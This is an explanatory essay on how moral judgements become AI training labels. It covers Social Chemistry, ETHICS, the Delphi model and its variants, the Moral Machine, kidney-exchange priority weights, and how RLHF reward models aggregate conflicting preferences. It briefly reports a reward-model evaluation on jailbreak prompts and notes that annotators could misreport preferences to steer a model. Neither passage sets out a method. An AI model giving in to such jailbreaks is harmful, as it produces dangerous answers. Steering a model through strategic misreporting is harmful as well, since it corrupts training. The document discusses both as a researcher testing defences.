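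After Hall's experiment, we can't rely on the interviewees' accounts of how they decided either. To tell learning from noise, a researcher could instead show a person two of her own conflicting answers and ask which she stands by and what she thinks is wrong with the other. This would show which answer she still accepts after criticizing the other, though not what caused either one. Royzman's interviewers similarly confronted students with their contradictions, but McHugh and colleagues would warn that people in that position may just want to look consistent. Asking again a few weeks later, without pointing out the contradiction, would help.

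## Moral verdicts as training labels

Keswani and colleagues paid for repeated answers to the same questions, but researchers who build training data usually spend their money on as many different cases as possible. The question-answering system Delphi learned from datasets with many different cases. Tracing one judgement from the worker who typed it to the trained model helps show what information is lost.

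### One worker's rule of thumb

Most of Delphi's training data derives from *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), a dataset built from 104,000 one-line situations. About 62,000 were titles of posts on two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The rest were sentences from short everyday stories and headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. Reddit users vote on who was in the wrong, but Forbes and colleagues ignored the votes. Instead, they asked online workers to write one to five "rules of thumb" about each situation, as if to teach a five-year-old how to behave, and collected 292,000 in total. A rule of thumb joins a judgement to an action, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am".

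Suppose one of the titles had been "telling my sister her novel is excellent when I found it dull". Anna might have written "It's wrong to lie to your family", Ben "It's bad to let someone waste their savings", Chloe "It's insulting to treat adults as fragile" and Dev "You should keep your promises". The dataset would then have recorded four different objections that the label "wrong" alone would not distinguish.

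The dataset would not have recorded whether the lie was wrong, all things considered. One of the paper's examples is about punching a friend who stole from the narrator. Under its rules of thumb, injuring people, stealing and betraying a friend are wrong, and wanting revenge is acceptable, but the dataset has no field for which rule decides the case. The rules are closer to Ross's prima facie duties than to verdicts.

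Another worker usually annotated each rule. She wrote out the action ("lying to your family") and marked the judgement expressed in the rule on a five-point scale from very bad to very good. Forbes and colleagues told her to record the writer's judgement even if she disagreed. She could show her disagreement only by estimating what share of people would accept the judgement, from about 1 per cent to over 90. So for most rules, the dataset's measure of controversy is one person's guess. When 50 workers each rated the same 400 rules, women and city-dwellers tended to expect slightly more agreement than others. The worker also marked which of five moral foundations the rule involved (care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity), which gives a rough record of why the action matters.

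Only 137 workers took part, after a paid test and a manual review of their first rules. Of these, 89 per cent were white and 94 per cent had lived in the United States for ten years or more. On average, each would have written more than 2,000 rules.

### Four other ways to get a label

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, introduced ETHICS, a dataset of over 130,000 examples about justice, deontology (the ethics of duty), virtue, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, someone describes what they did, and the label records whether it was acceptable. Online workers wrote the short cases, which are one or two sentences long, and the long ones came from Reddit. The researchers chose cases that would not divide people, so they left out subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

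The Japanese dataset *JETHICS*, which follows the construction methods of ETHICS, also removes disagreement by discarding any example on which the workers checking the label are split. Some disagreement remains. The checkers' agreement on which of two situations brings more well-being was only 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Clear cases suit a test of basic moral knowledge, since a model that gets them wrong plainly lacks some of that knowledge. But because the test includes only cases on which annotators agreed, their agreement isn't evidence of how far people agree. Rawls also discarded judgements that divided people, but he considered only the judgements of competent judges.

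For Moral Stories, a 2021 dataset by Denis Emelin and colleagues, workers received a rule from Social Chemistry and wrote a short story around it, with a situation, an intention, one action that follows the rule, one that breaks it, and the consequences of each. The workers were not asked for a verdict. The action that breaks the rule counts as bad because the worker wrote it to break the rule, so a worker who thought the rule silly would have produced the same label. These labels cannot support the rules, for the same reason that Rawls excluded judgements people reach by applying a principle.

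Maarten Sap and colleagues built Social Bias Frames in 2020 from social media posts. Annotators marked whether a post was offensive or lewd and whether its writer meant to offend. They also named the group it targeted and wrote out the stereotype it implied. The stereotype field comes close to giving a reason, because it explains what is offensive about the post. Scruples has no such field, but readers can tell from its scores whether a vote was three to two or unanimous.

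### The Commonsense Norm Bank

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, a 2022 paper on Delphi, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe merging the five sources into a single collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank. They used templates to turn each entry into questions or statements with short answers.

| Source | Items | An example, with its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry, actions | 971,620 | "Can I change plans if there's a good reason?" It's okay |
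| Social Chemistry, rules | 477,514 | "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend" No, it's ok |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | "Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags" It's fine |
| Scruples | 28,296 | "making a friend cry" or "not wanting to visit my brother" The second |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,242 | "Posting guys, I beat cancer patients" It's bad |
| ETHICS, short commonsense cases | 20,948 | "I used the food with permission" It's good |

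Anna's rule would have passed through several templates. The statement "It's wrong to lie to your family" gets the answer "Yes, it's wrong". A program reverses the judgement, so "It's okay to lie to your family" gets the answer "No, it's wrong". The action alone, "lying to your family", appears once as a description, once as a question, and twice more with the Reddit title attached.

Forbes and colleagues asked for rules that apply beyond the situation, but by attaching the title, the template turns Anna's general rule into a judgement on this particular lie. If another worker had written "It's kind to encourage your sister", the same template would have produced an item approving of encouragement in the same situation. The Norm Bank could then contain both a condemnation and an approval of what the brother did, with nothing to show which consideration matters more.

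The templates also explain the collection's size. About 87 per cent of its 1.67 million items come from Social Chemistry, and therefore from the work of 137 people. If each story in Moral Stories supplied two actions in six wordings, the 144,000 items from that source come from 12,000 stories. Rewording helps a model handle the different ways users ask a question, but it adds no new human judgement.

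Three of the sources had recorded something like a reason that might explain the verdict, but the templates omit it. For the judgements of actions, Jiang and colleagues took the action, situation and judgement from Social Chemistry, but left out the moral foundation and the estimate of how many people would agree. The training data therefore doesn't distinguish a rule that its annotator expected half the public to reject from one that nobody disputes. They used the actions, situations and intentions from Moral Stories, but not the rule that made an action good or bad. From Social Bias Frames, they kept whether a post was offensive or lewd, but dropped the stereotype.

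### Training Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) give the fullest report on the finished system in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They started with UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-weight language model T5-11B that had extra training on questions about everyday life. They hoped this training would help, since judging whether a child may touch a socket with a coin requires knowing about electricity. They trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank for 400,000 updates, using 16 examples at a time. Four passes through the data took about 72 hours.

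For a described action, the model learned to produce a number standing for good, discretionary (up to the person) or bad, followed by a few words such as "it's rude". For a statement, it learned to agree or disagree. According to the 2022 account, a model trained directly from T5, without the extra training on everyday questions, matched the labels almost as often.

Delphi's builders present training on the Norm Bank's judgements as a large-scale version of Rawls's 1951 procedure, but critics dispute the comparison. The builders call Delphi a descriptive model and do not endorse those judgements as correct.

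### What the 92.8 per cent measures

In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi's predictions match the workers' labels on 92.8 per cent of examples held back from training. To get this figure, they asked three workers whether each of Delphi's written answers to 1,000 examples was plausible, and took the majority opinion. The 2022 account gives 91.2 per cent for judgements of described actions and 94.3 per cent for statements, which average 92.75 per cent. The 92.8 per cent figure therefore seems to measure how often a majority of new workers found the answer plausible, which is a looser test than matching the recorded label.

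Delphi's score on exact matches depends on the number of classes. It picked the recorded class out of good, discretionary and bad 80.4 per cent of the time. This rose to 93.5 per cent when the researchers merged good with discretionary, because the line between them is often unclear (eating apples could be either). A program that always gave the most common answer would have scored 40.6 per cent with three classes and 66.1 per cent with two. So Delphi clearly learned a good deal, though it confused good with discretionary more often than it confused either with bad.

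The model reached 86.9 per cent accuracy with a thousandth of the training data, around 1,400 items, and the rest of the data raised that only to 93.2 per cent. This is probably both because the language model had already learned most of what it needed from ordinary text and because most of the cases were easy. Neither explanation would make the score a good guide to hard cases.

### Changing the circumstances

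Jiang and colleagues also tested whether Delphi could adjust its answer when the details changed. They wrote 259 situations by adding circumstances to simple acts. Delphi classed ignoring a friend's phone call as rude, but as acceptable if the two had just had a fight. It rated mowing the lawn late at night negatively unless the person lived in the middle of nowhere.

Delphi got 88.7 per cent of these situations right. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, got 72.6 per cent right after seeing 30 worked examples, which gives the 16.1-point gap that the 2025 paper reports. With only three examples, GPT-3 did somewhat better, at 75.4 per cent. When an added detail changed people's judgement, Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5 per cent of cases it moved by the same amount.

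A model could pass some of these tests with a shortcut. Delphi condemned killing a bear, accepted it "to save a child" and condemned it again "to please a child", as it would if it had simply learned that "save" excuses things. But it also condemned exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child, so it was not relying on that word alone. Jiang and colleagues admit, though, that questions such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs" lead Delphi to make mistakes that people rarely make.

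The 137 workers' moral judgements can also influence stories they have never read, when another program uses Delphi to choose what to write. In one experiment, a story-writing program proposed five versions of the next sentence, and Delphi scored each by how likely it was to be morally good rather than bad. The program kept the version with the highest score, or picked at random if several scored very highly. People rated the resulting stories 12.1 to 30.5 per cent better on qualities such as care and fairness than the best stories written without Delphi.

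### Human rights and table manners

Jiang and colleagues looked for prejudice by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any failure to affirm a right as evidence of bias.

Delphi failed on 1.3 per cent of the statements, or roughly a hundred. It failed on none of the statements about gender or sexual orientation, but on 6.07 per cent of those about social and economic status, including some about poor and homeless people. It also did worse than average on statements about people from the Middle East and North Korea. A few failures concerned people described as rich or beautiful, which writers seldom mention except to make a point about privilege.

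When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the failure rate fell to 0.2 per cent. The first wording can be read as a description, and in many places it would be false that poor people have all their rights in practice. Some of what the test counted as bias may therefore have come from an unintended reading of the sentence. This ambiguity does not explain why homeless people and people from North Korea still fared worse under the second wording. The test is also narrow, since a model could affirm everyone's right to property and still judge a poor man's conduct more harshly than a rich man's.

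Delphi's judgements about manners reflected the nationality of its annotators. It correctly classified greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also classified eating with your left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean and offensive. More votes from the same workers would not have corrected this, because most of them presumably did not know the custom.

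### Delphi+

By 2022, the public had asked Delphi more than four million questions through a website. Jiang and colleagues chose 78,131 of these questions for a new round of training. About 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 concerned race, and 30,000 concerned other identities such as religion or nationality. At least three workers reviewed each question and Delphi's answer, and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. This produced 200,000 more question-and-answer pairs. Where workers disagreed, the researchers kept the conflicting answers instead of taking a vote.

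They trained a new model, Delphi+, on these pairs together with the Norm Bank. It failed on 0.7 per cent of the human-rights statements, down from 1.3, and on 0.1 per cent of those containing "should", down from 0.2. Failures on statements about social and economic status fell from 6.07 to 2.02 per cent. Failures on statements about religion doubled from 0.22 to 0.44 per cent, though both rates are very small. Accuracy on the Norm Bank barely changed.

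The researchers call this a step towards guiding the model by principle. Their own values affected only the choice of questions, and workers still supplied every answer. Showing workers Delphi's answer first was cheaper than asking them afresh, but a worker who sees "it's okay" already filled in may, like Hall's participants, simply accept it.

### DelphiHYBRID

Another extension, DelphiHYBRID, combines explicit moral rules with the learned judgements. The rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to set out the moral system that thoughtful people already use. They include prohibitions on killing, causing pain, disabling and deceiving. Jiang and colleagues say that other rules would have served as well and that they do not endorse Gert's theory.

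Delphi on its own labelled "mass genocide for greater good" neutral. DelphiHYBRID first splits the question into parts and rewords it, and Delphi then labels each part and paraphrase. Delphi labelled two paraphrases bad, "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good" and "mass genocide in the name of the greater good". It also labelled the part "mass genocide" bad and the part "achieve a greater good" good.

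A separate model called COMET lists what people would ordinarily infer about the event, such as its likely effects and what those involved want. A program counts the morally loaded terms in these inferences and applies the rules to the counts. For this event, the program applied rules six times, including "do not kill" twice, and got the answer "bad" each time.

Each of these eleven judgements is a node in what the researchers call a moral constraint graph. A node has the value 1 for good, 0 for neutral or −1 for bad. The program draws a line between any two nodes that conflict logically. A sentence and its paraphrase ought to get the same judgement, for instance, so a neutral answer to one conflicts with "bad" for the other. The program then decides which nodes to keep. Let xᵢ be 1 if it keeps node i and 0 if it drops it, and let wᵢ be the node's weight. The program chooses the values that

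maximise Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ is 0 or 1 and xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ.

The second sum covers only the conflicting pairs. The constraint lets xᵢⱼ be 1 only if the program drops at least one node of the pair, and otherwise forces it to be 0. The score is therefore the total weight of the nodes kept plus one point for each conflict removed. Delphi's judgements of the original question and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, and all other nodes have a weight of 1.

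Suppose, for simplicity, that the only conflicts are between the neutral answer and eight other nodes: the two paraphrases and the six applications of the rules. Keeping all eleven nodes scores 17 points. Dropping the neutral answer loses its 3 points but gains 8 by removing the conflicts, for a total of 22, so the program drops it. If the neutral answer had conflicted only with the paraphrases, dropping it would have lost 3 points and gained 2, so the program would have kept it.

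Finally, the program takes a majority vote among the remaining nodes and concludes that mass genocide for the greater good is bad. In this example, a vote among all eleven nodes would have given the same result, because nine of them were already "bad". The correction came more from the extra questions and rules than from the optimisation.

DelphiHYBRID was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on a set of the website's morally charged questions that had been difficult for Delphi, but 2.0 points less accurate on a sample of the Norm Bank. The researchers consider this a good trade-off, because a reader can inspect the graph, see that "do not kill" counted against the act, and change a rule that seems wrong. The graph is more informative than a bare "it's bad", but counting loaded words is a crude way to decide whether a rule applies. The researchers also chose the weights by seeing what worked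 on development data, so the weights are not estimates of moral importance. The test of success was itself a vote, with five annotators per question.

### General models since Delphi

The comparisons that made Delphi look exceptional are now out of date. On the Norm Bank, GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent without worked examples and 82.8 per cent with 30 of them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 79.4 and 79.5 per cent without examples. Delphi had trained on more than a million items in the Norm Bank's own style, so it could predict when annotators would write "rude" and when they would write "okay". Thirty examples raised GPT-3's score by more than 22 points, which suggests that the gap with Delphi came more from unfamiliarity with the task than from a lack of moral knowledge.

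By 2025, a general model could do about as well as Delphi on this sort of label without special training. *JETHICS* tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o in Japanese, giving it eight examples from each category, and it matched 94.3 per cent of the commonsense labels. Delphi was evaluated on a different test, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and would probably do at least as well.

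GPT-4o averaged 71.3 per cent over all categories and scored 44.5 per cent on virtue. These scores understate the share of individual questions it answered correctly, because in most categories a model gets credit only if it answers every question in a group correctly. The virtue questions come in groups of five, so guessing would get about 3 per cent of groups right. If errors were independent, a score of 44.5 per cent would mean about 85 per cent of the individual answers were right.

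Some of GPT-4o's remaining errors on commonsense cases involved Japanese customs. It judged it acceptable to sing the theme song of a children's cartoon at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony, which the annotators had marked as unacceptable. It also judged it wrong to recommend sweet and sour pork to a junior colleague with a shrimp allergy, which they had marked as acceptable. GPT-4o may have been wrong about what is in the dish, or it may have applied a stricter standard of care around allergies. Either way, the score counts one error. Models and people can also differ in their factual beliefs or moral standards when their answers match, which is why *Agreement Is Not Alignment* compares people's reasons with those that models give.

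## Combining many people's judgements into one model

When annotators disagree, whoever trains the model has to combine their answers into one output. Any method of doing this, such as voting, averaging or fitting a statistical model, is an aggregation rule. Two rules can give opposite results for the same judgements, so choosing between them is partly a moral decision.

### The majority label and the whole distribution

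Suppose that five annotators judge the brother's lie, and three call it wrong and two acceptable. The majority label is "wrong", and the other two answers disappear. The researchers could instead keep the whole distribution, 0.6 for "wrong" and 0.4 for "acceptable". If pₖ is the share of annotators who gave answer k, and qₖ is the probability the model gives to that answer, training usually tries to minimise

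loss = −Σ pₖ log qₖ.

The loss is lowest when every qₖ equals pₖ, so a model trained on the distribution learns to give "wrong" a probability of 0.6. With the majority label, p is 1 for "wrong", so training pushes the model towards certainty, just as it would after a unanimous vote. Training Delphi+ on the workers' conflicting answers is like training it on a distribution, because three examples labelled "wrong" and two labelled "acceptable" have the same combined effect as the distribution.

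Majority labels from small panels are also unreliable. If 60 per cent of a population would call the lie wrong, most members of a random panel of five will call it acceptable about 32 per cent of the time.

A model can match the majority on most questions and still misrepresent how much people agree. Dickerson and colleagues gave each of eight language models their 14 kidney choices 60 times. Depending on the model, 0.2 to 6.2 per cent of answers favoured the less popular patient, compared with about 17 per cent of people's answers. Extra training on a small set of human decisions brought models closer to people's choices and made them more likely to express indecision, but they still did not match people's uncertainty. Newer models have since replaced most of the eight.

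Whether a model should reproduce the spread of people's judgements depends on its purpose. A model that reports public opinion should reproduce it. But a program that allocated kidneys and chose the minority's preferred patient one time in six would treat identical patients differently. The distribution is a better record of people's judgements than the majority label, but anyone who has to make a decision still needs a rule for turning the distribution into a choice.

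### The Moral Machine

The best-known collection of moral verdicts comes from the Moral Machine, a website where Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues gathered 39.6 million decisions about self-driving cars. A visitor sees a car whose brakes have failed and two possible outcomes, each killing a different group. The outcomes differ in whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and how many victims there are of each of 20 character types, including pregnant women, doctors and dogs. The visitor picks an outcome in each of 13 such dilemmas, without giving reasons.

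The website was originally meant to find out how people make such decisions. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used its data to build a system that could make them. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) draws attention to this change of purpose. Noothigattu and colleagues had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people. They meant the system to choose only when a car had no technical way to avoid the accident and the law did not settle what to do.

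The system represents each outcome as a list x of 23 numbers, such as how many doctors die. Each voter i has a list wᵢ of 23 weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives wᵢ·x, the value of that outcome to the voter. Her choices also contain some random noise, so that

P(voter i prefers x to z) = Φ(wᵢ·x − wᵢ·z),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and a difference of 1 into 0.84. A program finds the weights that make the voter's recorded choices most probable. It then averages the weights of all N voters:

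w̄ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N.

A car facing a dilemma would calculate w̄·x for each outcome still open to it and choose the highest.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that once a single averaged model stands in for the voters, holding a vote would not change the result. The model's highest-scoring outcome would win, or tie for first place, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up someone's ranking. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions.

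The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds, because averaging settles the voters' disagreements before any vote is taken. Suppose two voters value an outcome 1 point above its rival, and a third values it 3 points below. By the formula, the first two would choose it 84 per cent of the time and the third almost never, so it would get about 56 per cent of their votes. But the averaged model ranks it lower than its rival, because its average value is a third of a point less. Someone whose choices are very consistent gets large weights, and so influences the average more than someone who wavers.

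Such reversals seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. The averaged model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models in 98.2 per cent of 3,000 test dilemmas with two options, and in 95.1 per cent of 3,000 with ten. This shows that the average is a good substitute for the individual models, but not that those models are accurate. With simulated voters, models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter led to the correct winner 84.3 per cent of the time, but Moral Machine voters made only about 14 comparisons each.

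Noothigattu and colleagues admit that many visitors may have been badly informed or in a hurry, but they expect much of this noise to cancel out across so many people. Errors that visitors share would remain. They also describe a later project with a food charity in Pittsburgh, in which a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff voted. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the fitted models predicted about 90 per cent of their choices.

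### Priority weights for kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients whose relatives or friends are willing to donate but are medically incompatible swap donors with one another. A program looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and often several sets allow the same number. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used the public's moral judgements to break these ties.

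They first asked 100 people which features of a patient an allocation policy morally ought to take into account, and which it ought not to. Age, behaviour that affects health and general health were the most popular, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably made people more likely to name it. Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These features combine to make eight different patients, and everybody judged all 28 pairs.

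Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient i a score pᵢ such that

P(a randomly chosen person prefers i to j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

The score of a young, healthy, light drinker was set at 1. An otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236, and an old, heavy drinker with cancer in remission scored 0.003.

In simulations covering five years, the program matched about 62 per cent of patients whether or not it used the scores. When it used them, patients with the highest score got a match nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. The scores mainly affected patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donors' blood types. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order made very little difference.

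The scores do not measure how much each patient's life matters. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if nine people in ten would save a young patient rather than an old one, it does not follow that the young patient's life is worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues make a similar point and do not recommend their weights for real exchanges, whose organisers would need to consult patients, donors and doctors.

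The kidney system in effect takes a vote, although Noothigattu and colleagues say it does not. Its eight scores rank the patients in exactly the order of how often people chose them, from 94.0 per cent of the time for the top patient to 6.4 per cent for the bottom one. This match is not a coincidence, and it can also occur when companies train chatbots.

### One scale for everybody

Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators see a prompt and two possible answers, and pick the better one. Researchers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a a number r(a), so as to predict these choices. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards, while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour. The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula in this form:

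P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

It is the kidney formula with r as the logarithm of p. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 0.5 probability of being picked. The probability rises to 0.73 for an answer one point ahead and 0.88 for an answer two points ahead. To fit the rewards, the program minimises the sum of −log P over all recorded choices, where P is the formula's probability for the answer the annotator picked.

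The formula includes the two answers but not the person choosing between them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this makes annotators interchangeable and treats their conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one shared truth. If 55 per cent of people always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, the pooled data look the same as if everyone picked A 55 per cent of the time.

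A single scale also restricts the patterns that a model can represent. If A is one point ahead of B, and B is one point ahead of C, then A must be two points ahead of C. The model must then predict that 88 per cent of people prefer A to C, whatever people said. It cannot represent a population in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though each person may have a consistent ranking.

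### How the majority's first choice can lose

Suppose that the brother asks a chatbot what to tell his sister about her novel, and annotators compare three answers:

- A: tell her plainly that it is dull.
- B: tell her what he liked, then say that parts of it dragged.
- C: tell her that it is excellent.

Fifty-five per cent of the annotators rank A first, B second and C third. The other 45 per cent dislike bluntness more than lying, so they rank B first, C second and A third. A beats each of the others by 55 to 45. An option that beats every other option in a head-to-head comparison is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician.

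His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a different rule, the Borda count, which ranks options by how many comparisons they win overall. Adding up the share of people who prefer each answer to each of its rivals gives:

A: 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10
B: 0.45 + 1.00 = 1.45
C: 0.45 + 0.00 = 0.45

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, if it has unlimited data from evenly sampled pairs and can give each answer any reward. Like the Borda count, the model would put answer B first because everybody prefers it to C, even though most people prefer A.

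The proof depends on a property of the best fit. If the predicted probabilities that A wins its comparisons added up to less than the observed shares, raising A's reward would improve the fit, and if they added up to more, lowering it would. At the best fit the two totals are therefore equal for every answer:

Σ P(a preferred to b), as predicted = Σ (share of people who prefer a to b),

where both sums run over all of a's rivals. An answer's predicted total rises with its reward, so the answer with the highest Borda score must have the highest reward. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove the result for training that includes a small penalty on large rewards, when the totals are only approximately equal.) Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who assumed that a single scale really did generate the choices.

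In the example, if A's reward is 0, then B's is about 0.53 and C's is about −0.99. The fitted model gets all three comparisons wrong to some extent:

| Comparison | Share of annotators | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| A over C | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The model's predictions for A add up to 1.10, as they should, but it predicts that 63 per cent of people prefer B to A when only 45 per cent do. More annotators would not fix this error, because it comes from the formula.

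With C included, A would need the support of more than two-thirds of the annotators to come first. Without C, A would win with 55 per cent, even though nobody ranks C first. A would also win if C appeared less than about 22 per cent as often as A and B did, so a program that happened to generate fewer white lies could reverse the chatbot's advice.

Near-duplicates can have the same effect. If the program generated nine slightly different wordings of A, and annotators had no preference among them, each would score higher than B. Halpern and colleagues note that language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Researchers can delete exact copies, but deciding whether two differently worded answers are the same is harder.

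One argument for B is that no annotator ranks it last, whereas 45 per cent rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, which may suit a chatbot that serves everyone. They also report the standard criticism that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the Borda count's failure to elect Condorcet winners among the known defects that RLHF inherits. Either way, a high reward does not necessarily mean that most people think an answer is best.

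Many companies settle each comparison by majority vote before they fit the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, the ranking then follows a different rule, named after A. H. Copeland, which counts how many rivals an option beats by a majority. A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first. In this example, replacing the distribution with majority labels changes the advice that the brother gets.

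The theorem describes an ideal case. Real annotators see only a few of the possible answers to each prompt, and a neural network estimates the rewards of the rest from their similarity to answers in its training data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can give a vast range of answers and changes as researchers collect more data. The Borda count therefore indicates what a reward model tends to do but does not exactly describe any commercial system.

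### Honest answers and strong feelings

The Borda count can also reward people for misreporting their preferences. The 55 per cent who favour plain speaking (A) could claim to prefer the white lie (C) to the tactful answer (B). A's score would stay at 1.10, B's would fall to 0.90 and C's would rise to 1.00, so A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators could influence a model this way. Most paid annotators probably don't care enough to try, but an organised group might.

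Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to American universities. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, which are aid for students from poor families. A reward model trained on their comparisons will steer the chatbot away from the subject, even though the information matters a great deal to the minority who need it. The model's input does not include who made each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the model's input.

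More comparisons of the same kind would not always show which of two answers people value more on average. Suppose half of a population values answer A at 3 points and the other half values it at −1, while everyone values answer B at 0. A's average value is 1, so A is better on average. If the two halves instead valued A at 1 and −3, its average would be −1 and B would be better. In both cases half the population chooses A and half chooses B, so no method that uses only their choices can tell the cases apart.

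In another of their examples, the reward model's favourite has less than half the average value of the best answer:

| Answer | Value to each group | Average value | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 for 60 per cent of people, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Second | 3 for 90 per cent of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Third | 2 for everybody | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The 10 per cent who value the second answer at 1 all value the first at 0. A majority prefers the first answer to each of the others, and the first answer has by far the highest average value, but the reward model ranks the second answer highest.

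It is not obvious that strong feelings should count for more on moral questions. For example, the voter in Dworkin's essay who said that homosexuals made him sick felt strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves say that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

Their own remedy is to have the model learn a range of possible scores for each answer instead of just one. They tried it on a public dataset in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1 per cent of the jailbreaks. A model that learned a range of scores, and ranked answers by the bottom of their range,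 did so for 13.4 per cent. It picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model.

Ranking answers by the bottom of their range protects people who strongly object to an answer, even if they are few. This makes sense when an answer gives instructions for building a weapon. But the same method would make a chatbot avoid the subject of divorce if a few annotators were horrified by any mention of it.

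### Choosing the rule openly

Economists and political theorists have studied such problems for decades in social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues proposed that AI developers use this theory to choose their aggregation rule deliberately. They expect the resulting systems to be fairer, more widely accepted and more accurate on factual questions. The hope for greater accuracy goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem.

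Social choice theory does not supply a perfect rule. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow wanted a rule that could combine any set of people's rankings of three or more options into one complete and consistent collective ranking. The rule had to put one option above another if everybody did, and the collective order of two options had to depend only on how people ranked those two. He proved that only dictatorships, which copy one person's ranking whatever everyone else thinks, meet all these conditions. The Borda count fails the last condition, because where people rank C can change whether A or B wins. Conitzer and colleagues report that the usual response to Arrow's theorem is to relax this condition, so avoiding dictatorship may require accepting some sensitivity to other options.

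They illustrate the choice with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three voting rules each elect a different option from the same votes. The Borda count elects C. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and passes those votes to the voters' next choices, so A wins by 12 to 11. In pairwise comparisons, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10 and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest of these victories, A's over B, and elects B.

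Conitzer and colleagues suggest several points in training where developers could use an explicit rule to combine people's judgements. In one proposal, a jury of annotators ranks the answers to each prompt, and developers combine the rankings using a published rule and train the reward model on the result. In another, a model learns to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer. Developers then apply their chosen rule to the ratings it predicts for a sample of people who represent everyone the system affects. This could correct for unrepresentative annotators, such as the 137 workers behind Social Chemistry, but only if the model accurately predicts the views of the missing groups.

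The best rule may depend on the kind of feedback. Suppose three people rate an answer out of 10, and their honest ratings are 6, 6 and 3. If developers use the average, the third person can lower it from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. If they use the median, the result is 6 whatever she reports. Conitzer and colleagues also ask whether everyone's judgement should count equally or whether experienced evaluators should count for more. Rawls's 1951 procedure would have given no weight to people who were not competent judges.

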